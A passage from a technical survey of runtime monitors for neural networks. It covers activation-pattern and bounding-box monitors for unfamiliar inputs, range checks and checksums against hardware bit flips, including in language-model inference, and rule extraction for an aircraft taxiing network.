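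The best of the standard monitors raised false alarms on 0.62% of images. Recording all the values that small disturbances could produce, as well as the values observed, lowered this to 0.125%. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images per second, a plausible speed for a driving system, 0.62% is one false alarm every 16 seconds on average and 0.125% is one every 80 seconds. Even the lower rate is too high for a car to brake hard at every alarm. Some of the other monitors Cheng tried raised no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised any warning.

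Cheng also allowed the on/off threshold to be a value other than zero, such as the neuron's average. A neuron can also have two bits, which divide its values into four intervals labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The second bit makes Hamming distance harder to interpret, because moving from the second interval (01) to the third (10) changes two bits, while moving from the first (00) to the third changes only one.

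### Pattern monitors for larger networks

The 2018 experiments used small networks, and later researchers have replaced much of the method. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, judge that the original method cannot scale to any modern network. They store all the training patterns as plain arrays instead of in a decision diagram. For each new image, a graphics processor compares the image's pattern with every stored one to find the smallest Hamming distance. The comparisons are simple and run in parallel. The whole process took 8 milliseconds per image on one network and 15 on another.

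The smallest distance also serves as a score, so engineers can set the alarm threshold after building the record. Cheng and colleagues had to fix the distance when they built theirs.

Olber and colleagues extended the method to convolutional layers, where each filter produces a grid of activations. Recording every point would make the patterns far too long, so they keep only the highest value in each grid and count the filter as on if that value exceeds a chosen percentile. To decide whether an image is unfamiliar, the monitor either takes a vote across several layers or combines their distances into one score.

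They tested the monitor with images from entirely different datasets, which the 2018 paper had not done. Across 308 combinations of datasets, it reached an average AUROC of 0.914 at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones on the VGG-16 network, compared with 0.884 for the next best method. On the more modern ResNet-50, its lead shrank to 0.857 against 0.856. Results also varied widely with the training data. On VGG-16, the AUROC was above 0.999 when the network had learned handwritten digits, but only 0.77 when it had learned to sort small colour photographs into 100 classes. Good results on digits, the main test in 2018, are therefore weak evidence that the monitor works on harder tasks.

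The method also needs examples of unfamiliar images for tuning. No layer was best for every network and dataset, so the researchers chose layers, percentiles and thresholds using one outside dataset and tested on another. This is a fairer test than tuning and testing on the same outside data, but an engineer still has to guess what kinds of unfamiliar input to prepare for. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues find that the field still lacks a rigorous method for designing and validating such monitors, and they criticise their own clothing experiment for using only one kind of unfamiliar image.

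Other methods record more than one bit per neuron. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, combine a neuron's output with its influence on the decision, whereas the 2018 monitor used influence only to choose which neurons to watch. They report that their method outperformed 21 earlier methods on three sets of image benchmarks.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) record the share of positions at which each channel is on. With a network trained on ten classes of photographs, this measure alone separated very different images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.96. With 100 classes and outside images that resembled the training data, its AUROC fell to 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the activations of the layer before the output. For fully connected networks, Yahiaoui and colleagues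 use on/off patterns and Hamming distance only to sort the training data into groups. The monitor then checks new inputs against the numerical ranges recorded for each group.

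## Recorded ranges and clusters of neuron values

An on/off pattern records whether a neuron responded but not how strongly. A monitor can keep more of that information by storing the lowest and highest value that each neuron produced during training. For neuron i, with lowest value mᵢ, highest value Mᵢ and a small margin δ, the recorded range is

[mᵢ − δ, Mᵢ + δ]

The monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value falls outside its recorded range. The ranges of two neurons form a rectangle, and the ranges of d neurons form a box in d dimensions. Storing the box takes 2d numbers, however many training images went into it, and checking an input takes at most 2d comparisons. If new training data arrive, the engineer widens the ranges where necessary and doesn't need the old data.

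In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trace the idea to two teams that developed it independently. One team wanted to formally prove that a vision network could never produce an unsafe output. Proving this for every possible camera image was infeasible, so the team tried to prove only that no combination of activations inside the box leads to an unsafe output. This proof involves only the layers after the box. It doesn't cover inputs whose activations fall outside the box. The monitor detects these inputs, so an alarm means that the proof no longer applies.

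### One large box or two small ones

An example by Wu, Falcone and Bensalem in Katsaros and Nenzi's conference volume *Runtime Verification* (2023) has two neurons and five training inputs, with the activations

(0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2)

A single box around the training points runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. The middle and top right of the box contain no training points. The box still accepts the point (0.6, 0.8), although the two neurons never had high values together in training.

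The monitor can instead use two boxes, one for the first three points and one for the last two. The first box runs from 0.1 to 0.2 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 1.0 in the second. The other runs from 0.6 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.3 in the second. The point (0.6, 0.8) lies outside both, so the monitor raises an alarm. Together the two boxes cover an eighth of the area of the large one.

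Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build such boxes automatically. They run the training images through the trained network and collect the activations for each class, leaving out misclassified images. The k-means algorithm then sorts each class's activations into clusters around a chosen number of centres, which it places to minimise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centres. The researchers add clusters until one more would reduce this total by less than a set share, such as 7%, and then draw a box around each cluster.

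When the network assigns a class to a new image, the monitor checks only the boxes for that class. It accepts the decision if the activations lie in any of them. If the monitor covers several layers, the activations must pass this check at every layer.

The monitor never rejects a correctly classified image that went into its boxes. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that every alarm is genuine once the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further example of a known class would enlarge them. Nobody can confirm convergence from a finite set of examples, so the researchers imitated it by adding the test images of the known classes to the record. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because the monitor was then tested on the same images. More usefully, it still detected about as many images from unknown classes as before.

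For these tests, the researchers trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treated the other classes as unknown. They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small colour photographs and traffic signs. A simple alternative is to reject any image to which the network assigns a probability below 0.9 or 0.99, but this did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. The on/off pattern monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons when run on a laptop with 8 GB.

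The boxes were also faster. For the digits, building them took about 8 seconds and checking 10,000 images took 2. On/off patterns took 48 and 17 seconds, even though they covered only one layer and the boxes covered four. The 8 seconds appear to leave out the clustering, which took 159 seconds. Clustering happens once, before deployment, so the extra time matters little unless engineers retrain the network often.

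Small boxes need a lot of data. The traffic sign dataset has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to settle, so Henzinger and colleagues had to use fewer clusters and widen every box by 10%. In an experiment with five known and five unknown digits, widening the boxes by 9% would have removed all the false alarms. But they took this figure from the test results, so another set of images might need a different margin.

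### Neurons that vary together

A box limits each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons always had nearly equal values in training, from (0.1, 0.1) up to (0.9, 0.9). A box around these points also accepts (0.1, 0.9), even though those two values are far apart. Clustering helps because several small boxes can fit the points more closely than one large box, but each small box still has corners that contain no training points.

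Henzinger and colleagues tried to exclude these corners with "octagons", which also limit the sum and difference of every pair of neuron values. In the example, an octagon could limit the difference between the two values to 0.1. The number of limits grows with the square of the number of neurons, and checking the digits took 121 seconds instead of 2. Boxes on four layers detected more unknown digits than octagons on one layer and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison is uneven, but it suggests that monitoring more layers is a better use of computing time than using tighter shapes.

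A recorded minimum or maximum has another weakness, which is that it can depend on a single training image. If one odd photograph drove a neuron to 9 when it otherwise stayed below 3, the monitor will accept anything up to 9. The Gaussian variant uses the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ instead, and treats a value as unusual if it lies outside

[μ − κσ, μ + κσ]

where the engineer chooses κ. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations.

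A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a single neuron has an unusual value can produce many false alarms. With 100 neurons that vary independently, about 26% of ordinary inputs would have at least one value more than three standard deviations from its mean. The monitor that Cheng and colleagues describe therefore raises an alarm only if more than a set number of neurons are unusual. With a limit of two, the false alarm rate in this example drops to about 0.35%. Neurons in a real network influence one another, so engineers have to measure the actual rate.

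The tutorial also warns against assuming a normal distribution and recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but requires much wider ranges. It guarantees only that about 89% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, and guaranteeing 99.7% would require a range of about 18 standard deviations on either side.

A monitor that counts unusual neurons misses unusual combinations of values, just as a single box does. In the five-point example, the means are 0.4 and 0.56, and the standard deviations are about 0.35 and 0.30. Both values of the point (0.6, 0.8) are within one standard deviation of their means, so the monitor counts no unusual neurons.

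*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. The Gaussian part checks whether each neuron's value is typical, and the clusters account for correlations between neurons. This can work for the five points because, if a monitor calculates a separate mean and standard deviation for each of the two clusters, the point (0.6, 0.8) is about ten standard deviations from the first cluster's mean on one neuron and about eleven from the second cluster's mean on the other. Within a cluster, though, a per-neuron check can't detect whether two neurons normally rise and fall together.

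### Boxes for wrong decisions

Henzinger and colleagues leave misclassified images out of the record. Wu and colleagues put them in boxes of their own. For each class, they draw one set of boxes around the activations of images that the network correctly assigned to the class, and another around those of images that it wrongly assigned to it. The monitor then has three possible verdicts:

- "Accept" means that the activations lie in a box of correct decisions and in no box of wrong ones.
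- "Uncertain" means that they lie in boxes of both kinds.
- "Reject" covers everything else, including activations that lie in no box.

In the researchers' small worked example, the correct decisions for one class form two clusters, one with both neurons below about 0.22 and the other with both above 0.6. The wrong decisions lie in between, at roughly 0.28 to 0.39. A single box around all the correct decisions would contain the box of wrong ones, so the monitor would return "uncertain" for a new input at (0.3, 0.3). With two boxes for the correct decisions, one around each cluster, it returns "reject".

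Uncertain verdicts can therefore mean that the boxes are too coarse, in which case finer clusters will help. They can also mean that the network produces similar activations for right and wrong decisions, in which case redrawing the boxes on that layer will not separate them. To tell which it is, Wu and colleagues count how many recorded examples fall in the overlap. If the overlap holds more than about 10% of either the right or the wrong decisions, they check whether the nearest neighbours of each example are of the same kind. If most are, the boxes are too coarse.

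The "resolution" in resolution boxes measures how much empty space the clustering removes. Wu and colleagues divide the large box into equal cells, with as many along each side as there are training points, and count the cells that the small boxes touch. In the five-point example, the small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. An engineer can use this figure to see at which settings adding clusters still makes a difference. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers did a preliminary study of more complicated shapes and then chose boxes, partly because boxes take little memory to store and little computation to check.

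One experiment tested 480 monitors for a digit-recognition network, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings. Half of the test images were digits and half were clothing. With coarse clustering, the monitors raised few false alarms but missed many images that did not belong to the class. Finer clustering caught more of these images and in most cases reduced uncertain verdicts to zero or nearly zero.

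That last result looks better than it is. The network classified about 99% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves roughly 600 wrong decisions, or about 60 per class. Once the clusters are small, boxes around so few examples will rarely overlap with others. Wu and colleagues caution that the uncertain verdicts may disappear because the boxes have become too tight.

They also found no rule for choosing which layer to watch. The output layer worked best for the digit network, but the fourth layer from the end was usually better for a network trained on clothing. The best number of clusters also varied by class.

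### Widening the record for small disturbances

Ordinary changes in lighting or camera noise can push a neuron's value just outside its recorded range. Cheng calculates how far such changes could move each neuron's value and widens its range by that much. Using the same margin for every neuron would be cruder, because some may react much more than others.

The engineer chooses a limit Δ on the disturbance and the layer where it enters, which can be the input itself. For each training image, the algorithm lets every value at that layer shift by up to Δ in either direction. It then works forward to the monitored layer, calculating lower and upper bounds for each neuron from the previous layer's bounds, and widens the recorded ranges to include them.

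For example, the three-neuron network that measures the gap between two readings might have a training example of 3 and 1 and a limit of 0.1. The first reading can then range from 2.9 to 3.1 and the second from 0.9 to 1.1. Their difference is between 1.8 and 2.2, so the record for h₁ must include that range, while h₂ stays at 0.

The bounds always contain the true values, but they can be too wide. With readings of 1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ can each reach 0.2. Adding the upper bounds gives an output of up to 0.4, but the real output can't exceed 0.2 because h₁ and h₂ are never positive at the same time. Like boxes, the calculation doesn't account for how the neurons vary together. Cheng mentions two ways to calculate tighter bounds but used this simple one.

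For on/off patterns, a neuron counts as on if its whole range lies above the threshold and as off if none of it does. If only part of the range lies above it, the record allows either on or off.

The guarantee is as follows. Let gⱼ(x) be the j-th value that an input x produces at the layer where the disturbance enters. The monitor raises no alarm on x if there is a training input t such that

|gⱼ(x) − gⱼ(t)| ≤ Δ for every j

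All the values must be close to those of the same training input. If the disturbance enters at the input layer, every pixel of the new image must be within Δ of the corresponding pixel of one training image.

Few new images will meet that condition. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object into a bright one, a much larger change than any sensible Δ. Images that don't meet the condition may raise an alarm, so the proof sets no limit on the false alarm rate in service. The drop that Cheng measured on the race track is an experimental result. An engineer can apply the disturbance at a later layer, where the neuron values for two photographs of the same scene may be closer together, but then it is harder to say which images the guarantee covers.

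The guarantee also doesn't mean that the network's decision is correct. If an attacker finds a change smaller than Δ that makes the network give a wrong output for a training image, the monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm. The proof doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs will raise an alarm either, and widening the record can only make the monitor accept more of them.

### From boxes to scores

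The original box monitor treats an input just outside a box the same as one far outside it. Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, which Yahiaoui and colleagues published in March 2026, gives each input a score. One version counts how many values lie outside a box, and another adds up how far outside they are. The method calculates the score for every box of the class and keeps the lowest. In the five-point example, (0.6, 0.8) lies outside each small box on one neuron, by 0.4 for one box and 0.5 for the other, so it scores 1 by count and 0.4 by distance.

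If the network gives substantial probability to more than one class, the method can also average the classes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if two classes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and their boxes give scores of 10 and 30, the combined score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16.

The method covers convolutional layers as well as the layer just before the output. It records each filter's lowest and highest activation in the image, along with the share of positions where the filter is on. It also replaces k-means with a clustering method that merges two groups only if their most distant members are fairly close. This keeps the clusters compact, so the boxes contain less empty space. The new clustering method worked better than k-means in the researchers' tests.

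Yahiaoui and colleagues compared their method with other detectors that measure distance from the training data. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean of a class, taking into account how much the values spread and how they vary together:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z holds the activations, μ their means and Σ their variances and correlations (the covariance matrix). In the five-point example, (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8) are equally far from the mean in a straight line. Their Mahalanobis distances are about 0.8 and 1.9, because the first point fits the pattern that one neuron is low when the other is high. The method works less well if the activations don't form a single oval cloud. A nearest-neighbour detector makes no such assumption. It stores the activations of training images and measures how close a new input comes to the nearest ones.

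The tests used networks trained on small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on larger photographs in 200 or 1,000 classes (ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K). "Far" images, such as digits or textures, are very different from the training data, while "near" images show objects that resemble the known classes. Each entry gives the AUROC, followed by the false alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of the unfamiliar images. The boxes column uses the count averaged over classes.

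| Unfamiliar images | Boxes | Mahalanobis | Improved Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, CIFAR-10 | 0.945, 20.1% | 0.897, 32.2% | 0.922, 25.4% | 0.930, 24.3% |
| Far, CIFAR-100 | 0.887, 42.2% | 0.694, 72.3% | 0.829, 52.8% | 0.824, 53.7% |
| Far, ImageNet-200 | 0.948, 22.5% | 0.747, 61.7% | 0.881, 32.5% | 0.932, 27.3% |
| Far, ImageNet-1K | 0.951, 22.4% | 0.743, 62.9% | 0.864, 40.9% | 0.902, 34.1% |
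| Near, CIFAR-10 | 0.907, 34.0% | 0.842, 49.9% | 0.898, 38.9% | 0.906, 34.0% |
| Near, CIFAR-100 | 0.800, 58.2% | 0.587, 83.5% | 0.802, 55.5% | 0.802, 61.2% |
| Near, ImageNet-200 | 0.836, 58.4% | 0.619, 79.1% | 0.826, 54.0% | 0.816, 60.2% |
| Near, ImageNet-1K | 0.786, 66.2% | 0.554, 85.5% | 0.770, 65.0% | 0.711, 70.9% |

For very different images, the boxes beat the other distance-based detectors on both measures every time. For similar images, their lead was small or absent, and the improved Mahalanobis detector raised fewer false alarms on three of the four datasets. SCALE, which adjusts activations instead of measuring distances, beat the boxes on ImageNet-1K, scoring 0.965 and 16.5% on the two measures for far images and 0.814 and 59.8% for near ones.

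The false alarm rates are far too high for most safety uses. Even in the table's best case, a monitor set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images would flag one in five familiar ones. The rates only describe how well the boxes separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, so they don't show how many of the network's mistakes on familiar images the boxes would catch.

The choice of layers to monitor depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Yahiaoui and colleagues first monitored only the layer before the output, then added three earlier layers. On CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC for very different images from 0.835 to 0.900 but lowered it for similar ones from 0.796 to 0.771. Early layers detect colours, edges and textures, which are much the same in photographs of known and unknown animals.

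The method also works on vision transformers. On two trained on ImageNet-1K, it reached AUROCs of 0.823 and 0.830 for similar images, compared with 0.801 and 0.790 for the best of the other methods tested. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not use examples of unfamiliar images to tune it, whereas the on/off monitor of Olber and colleagues required them.

Boxes also take little memory and computation. A nearest-neighbour detector has to store and search a large set of training activations, whereas a box monitor needs only about 70 boxes for a class with 5,000 training images. On CIFAR-100, building the whole monitor took 60 seconds, most of it spent running the network on the training images. Scoring the test set added 0.8 seconds to the 4 seconds the network needed.

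## Range checks that catch hardware faults

Recorded ranges can warn of unfamiliar inputs, and they can also help when the input and the network are sound but a hardware fault corrupts a number. Radiation, a manufacturing defect or an ageing component can cause such a fault without crashing the program, so the network still returns an answer, computed with the wrong number. This is called silent data corruption, though papers on neural networks usually use the term only when the final output changes.

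Memory with error-correcting codes stores extra bits that let it repair a flipped bit. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) notes that cost usually limits this protection to selected memory blocks, and that the codes typically cannot repair several flips at once.

### One flipped bit

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its size is normally

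2^(E − 127) × (1 + F)

where E is the exponent bits read as a whole number and F is a fraction from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For 0.5, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and F is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit raises E to 254, which multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. The table shows what five different flips do to an activation of 0.5 whose recorded range is 0 to 10.

| Flipped bit | New value | Range check |
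|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | Caught |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Caught |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | Missed |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | Missed |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 | Missed |

Most of the missed flips are harmless. Researchers measure this by fault injection, in which they deliberately flip bits while a network runs and compare its output with that of an undisturbed run. When Geissler and colleagues did this with three image classifiers, between 1.3% and 2.4% of random single flips turned a correct classification into a wrong one, and none of these harmful flips was in a fraction bit.

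When the flipped bit was in a weight, the top exponent bit accounted for more than 99% of the harmful cases. Most weights are close to zero, so this bit is 0 and flipping it makes the weight enormous. The next few exponent bits are almost always 1, and flipping one of them makes the weight smaller. Activations vary more, and those of 2 or above already have a top exponent bit of 1, so flipping one of the other exponent bits can make them very large.

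A range check can still miss a harmful bit flip, as it did with the damaged weight in the three-neuron network. A single flip can cause that kind of damage. For example, flipping the lowest exponent bit of a weight of −1 changes it to −0.5.

### Plausible wrong outputs

The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that some failures of learned algorithms may not be detectable from outside. For example, a classifier with a corrupted weight still returns one of its usual classes. Geissler and colleagues tested a network that classifies objects in traffic camera images and found that faults in its activations most often led to the output "background". A black-box monitor cannot distinguish this output from a correct report of an empty road.

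Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, describe a fault that changed a steering network's output angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees. A monitor that stored the previous angle might detect such a jump, but it would have to allow for sharp turns.

The Club suggests one defence that needs no internal data. If bit flips tend to push a network towards a few particular classes, the system can repeat every classification that ends in one of them. This works for a brief fault in a calculation, but not for a corrupted weight in memory, because the second run uses the same weight.

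### Clipping values to a recorded range

Ranger, a method by Chen and colleagues, puts checks inside the network. The researchers first run about 20% of the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest outputs of each activation function, which turns a neuron's sum into its activation. When the network is in use, Ranger resets any value outside these bounds to the nearest bound. It is more a corrector than a monitor because it doesn't raise an alarm or repeat the calculation.

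Ranger also checks some steps after an activation function, such as pooling, which keeps only the highest or average value in each small area of an image. Suppose the recorded maximum is 10 after one activation function and 1,000 after the next, and a fault in the pooling step between them turns a 2 into 1,026. If Ranger checked only the activation functions, it would lower the value only to 1,000. Pooling cannot produce a value higher than its highest input, so Ranger applies the limit of 10 there as well.

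The researchers injected thousands of single-bit faults into each of eight networks, using ten inputs per network. In six image classifiers, Ranger lowered the average share of faults that changed the output from 14.92% to 0.44%. In a steering network from the company Comma.ai, the share fell from 24.98% to 0.49%, but in Nvidia's Dave network it fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%. Dave's last step converts its result to an angle in radians, and a small error before this step can cause a large error in the angle.

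These rates are much higher than those of Geissler and colleagues, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues used fixed-point numbers. Each bit of a fixed-point number adds a set power of two, so flips in many of the high bits cause large errors. The trials also left out faults in memory and in the last layer, where Ranger does not help.

### Clip, zero or report

Geissler and colleagues placed their checks at similar points and recorded the bounds from 143,000 training images. When used as alarms, the checks caught about 99% or more of the harmful faults. Nearly all the alarms for faults in weights were for harmful faults, compared with 82% to 98% of the alarms for faults in activations, depending on the network. The remaining alarms were for real faults that did not change the answer. An operator looking for failing hardware would count these alarms as correct too.

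They also compared several ways of resetting an outlier. Clipping it to the bound, as Ranger does, gave weak protection against corrupted weights, especially in the two shallower networks. One bad weight affects many activations, and clipping leaves them all at the highest recorded value. Setting outliers to zero cut the share of wrong answers to about 1% or less.

Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in tests without hardware faults. In one network, 5 of 50,000 ordinary images produced values above the recorded bounds. Clipping did not lower the network's accuracy, but zeroing made it misclassify three of the five. Five images are very few, but the concern is reasonable because, if hardware faults affect far fewer than one image in 10,000, most values above the bounds will come from unusual images.

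A third method, Backflip, may avoid the choice. It clips values up to twice the bound back to the bound, resets larger ones to 2, and zeroes only those more than 2⁶⁴ times the bound, which take a flip of the top exponent bit to produce. An unusual image whose values slightly exceed the range therefore loses little. In Geissler and colleagues' tests, Backflip protected the networks about as well as zeroing.

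Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid trained a second neural network to distinguish harmful faults from harmless ones, using traces of the first network's feature maps, the grids of activations that its filters produce. Their method also corrects the errors it detects. Chen and colleagues object that training the second network requires many examples of injected faults. A single input to a large classifier can involve over 30 million values that a fault could corrupt.

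Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, replaced the second network with a decision tree, whose rules a person can read. Their monitor reports errors but does not correct them. It sums the values in each feature map, calculates percentiles of these sums within a layer and compares them with ranges recorded from fault-free images. A bit flip typically raises the highest percentile greatly, whereas noise or blur in the image shifts many percentiles slightly. The monitor can therefore usually distinguish a hardware fault from a bad input, while an ordinary alarm on activations does not.

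Two to four percentile values from two or three layers were enough to catch 96% to 99.5% of the errors that changed the output, and 92% to 97% of the alarms were correct. But faulty cases outnumbered fault-free ones by about two to one in the data. Hardware faults are far rarer in service, so a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct. The decision tree was also trained on the same kinds of fault and image damage used in the tests.

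### The cost compared with running the network twice

Running a network twice roughly doubles the computation. If a brief fault affects one run, the outputs may differ, but the difference does not show which is right. A third run can make it possible to choose the output by majority vote. Chen and colleagues compare this method with others that need less computation. The figures come from several papers and are only roughly comparable.

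| Method | Harmful faults handled | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies and a vote | 100% | 200% |
| Duplicating selected calculations | about 60% | 30% |
| Schorn and colleagues' second network | 66.95% | 0.95% |
| Checksums on convolutional layers | 29.98% | under 8% |
| Ranger | 97.05% | 0.53% |

Ranger's 0.53% overhead is measured in arithmetic operations. In timed tests, the average run took about 2.4% longer with Ranger, at 9.64 milliseconds instead of 9.41. That delay is still small enough for a self-driving car. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that such a car has to process each camera frame within 33 milliseconds, and they cite an object detector that takes 25.5. Running that detector twice in succession would take 51 milliseconds, which is over the limit.

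Geissler and colleagues' percentile monitor increased the running time of object detectors by between 0.3% and 1.6%. It increased one classifier's running time by 10.7% and that of a small classifier, whose own calculations took little time, by 53.8%.

Unlike a range check, duplication needs no recorded ranges, so it still works after the network is retrained. It can also catch an error too small to push a value out of range. The satellite chip in *Safe-NEureka* (2026) runs calculations in duplicate for safety-critical tasks and uses the spare circuits to run faster at other times.

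### Checksums and bounds in language models

Large language models spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices, often across many chips. A checksum can test such a product without repeating it. To check C = AB, the system adds up each column of A, multiplies the row of totals by B and compares the result with the column totals of C. Take

A = [1 2; 3 1], B = [2 1; 0 3], C = [2 7; 6 6]

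where a semicolon starts a new row. The column totals of A are (4, 3), and multiplying them by B gives (8, 13), which are also the column totals of C. If a flip in the lowest exponent bit changes the 2 in C to 4, the first column adds up to 10 and the check fails.

A cheaper test limits the size of each entry. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

|Cᵢⱼ| ≤ ‖aᵢ‖ · ‖bⱼ‖

where ‖aᵢ‖ is the length of row i of A and ‖bⱼ‖ the length of column j of B (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). For the 2 in C, the limit is √5 × 2, or about 4.47. A corrupted value of 4 would pass, but 1.7 × 10³⁸ would not. This is a range check whose range comes from a mathematical model instead of recordings, so it needs no training data.

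In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared the size limit with checksums on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They flipped bits in 1 to 256 outputs of a randomly chosen layer and checked whether the generated text changed. Most faults did not change the text. The size limit was 99% as effective as checksums at detecting faults, and neither test raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs. Checksums added about 6% to 13% to the running time and the size limit added less than 5%, but the difference nearly disappeared when the model processed 64 requests together.

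The models used a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits as the 32-bit one, so a flip of the top exponent bit is just as easy to notice. But the 16-bit format has only seven fraction bits, and rounding makes the two sets of column totals differ slightly even without a fault, so a checksum needs a tolerance. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that a loose tolerance may explain why checksums did hardly better than the size limit.

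Some faults changed the text without triggering either test. A language model stores intermediate values for earlier words and reuses them when generating each new word, so a small error can affect everything that follows. Turning off this storage reduced the number of undetected changes.

The size limit did much worse in a mixture-of-experts model, keeping only 55% of the checksums' detection ability. In this kind of model, a small layer called a router chooses which parts of the network process each word. A slight error in the router's output can change which parts it selects, so the router needs the more exact checksums.

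Checksums can also be too sensitive. *ReaLM* (2025) points out that exact comparison causes unnecessary recomputation because it ignores a network's tolerance of small errors. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) therefore applies checksums only to selected layers and reports that this prevents most of the accuracy loss from faults with a fraction of the overhead of checking every layer.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults during training that caused invalid numbers, brief jumps in the training error and permanent changes to the weights. The simplest check is for invalid numbers in the training error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that with one 16-bit format, this check turned many crashes into temporary disruptions, but severe silent damage remained.

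*TrainSDC* (2026) checks internal values against a threshold, recomputes part of the attention calculation as a second check, and repeats the training step if either check fails. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. On two small language models, it detected 71% and 63% of the injected corruptions. On both models, it detected more than 78% of faults that changed 100,000 values, but only 41% to 43% of those that changed ten.

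All these figures depend on how well the injected faults imitate real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor and found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors. Chen and colleagues also tried two to five flips at once, each in a different value, and Ranger still lowered the share of harmful faults in two classifiers from 47.55% to 0.87%. They did not test several flips within the same value.

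## Rules extracted from a runway-taxiing network

Unlike a range check, which examines each value separately, a rule can link a combination of conditions on several neurons to a property of the output, for example that the network's estimate is wrong by more than a metre. Researchers from NASA, Boeing and several universities have tried such rules on a network that helps an aircraft taxi.

The network, TaxiNet, is part of an experimental Boeing system. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and the network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (the cross-track error) and its angle to the centreline in degrees (the heading error). A controller steers to reduce both errors, so a wrong estimate affects where the aircraft will be when the camera takes its next picture.

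Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues tested TaxiNet on 11,108 images (*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, 2023). Its estimates were off by an average of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees.

### Learning a rule

The rules come from a tool called Prophecy, which grew out of *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the current version. Each rule has the form

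σ(activations in one layer) ⇒ P(output)

where σ is a set of conditions on neurons and P is a property that the engineer chooses. Prophecy runs the network on labelled images, records the layer's activations and notes for each image whether P holds. It then builds a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the images by the state of one neuron. Wherever a branch ends in a group of images that all have the same label, the conditions along the branch form a rule. The number of images in the group is the rule's support.

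A toy network shows the process. Its image has two pixels, with brightness x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, each between 0 and 1. The painted line is bright, so a bright left pixel should mean that the aircraft is to the right of the line. The network calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₁ − h₂

and a positive y means "right of the line". Let P be the property that y is positive, and take four recorded images.

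| Pixels (x₁, x₂) | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Output y | P holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.7, 0.2 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.3 | −0.3 | No |
| 0.1, 0.6 | 0, 0.1 | −0.1 | No |

A split on h₁ separates the two groups perfectly, so the tree can produce the rule "if h₁ is on, y is positive", with a support of 2. The rule applies whether h₂ is on or off, whereas the on/off patterns of Cheng and colleagues fix the state of every monitored neuron.

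In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to the real taxiing network. One of their rules is that if five of the 100 neurons in a late layer are off, the position estimate is within one metre of the truth. The rule has a support of 1,792 images.

### Proving a rule

A rule that fits the recorded images may fail on others, so a solver searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but breaks the property. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the rule is proved.

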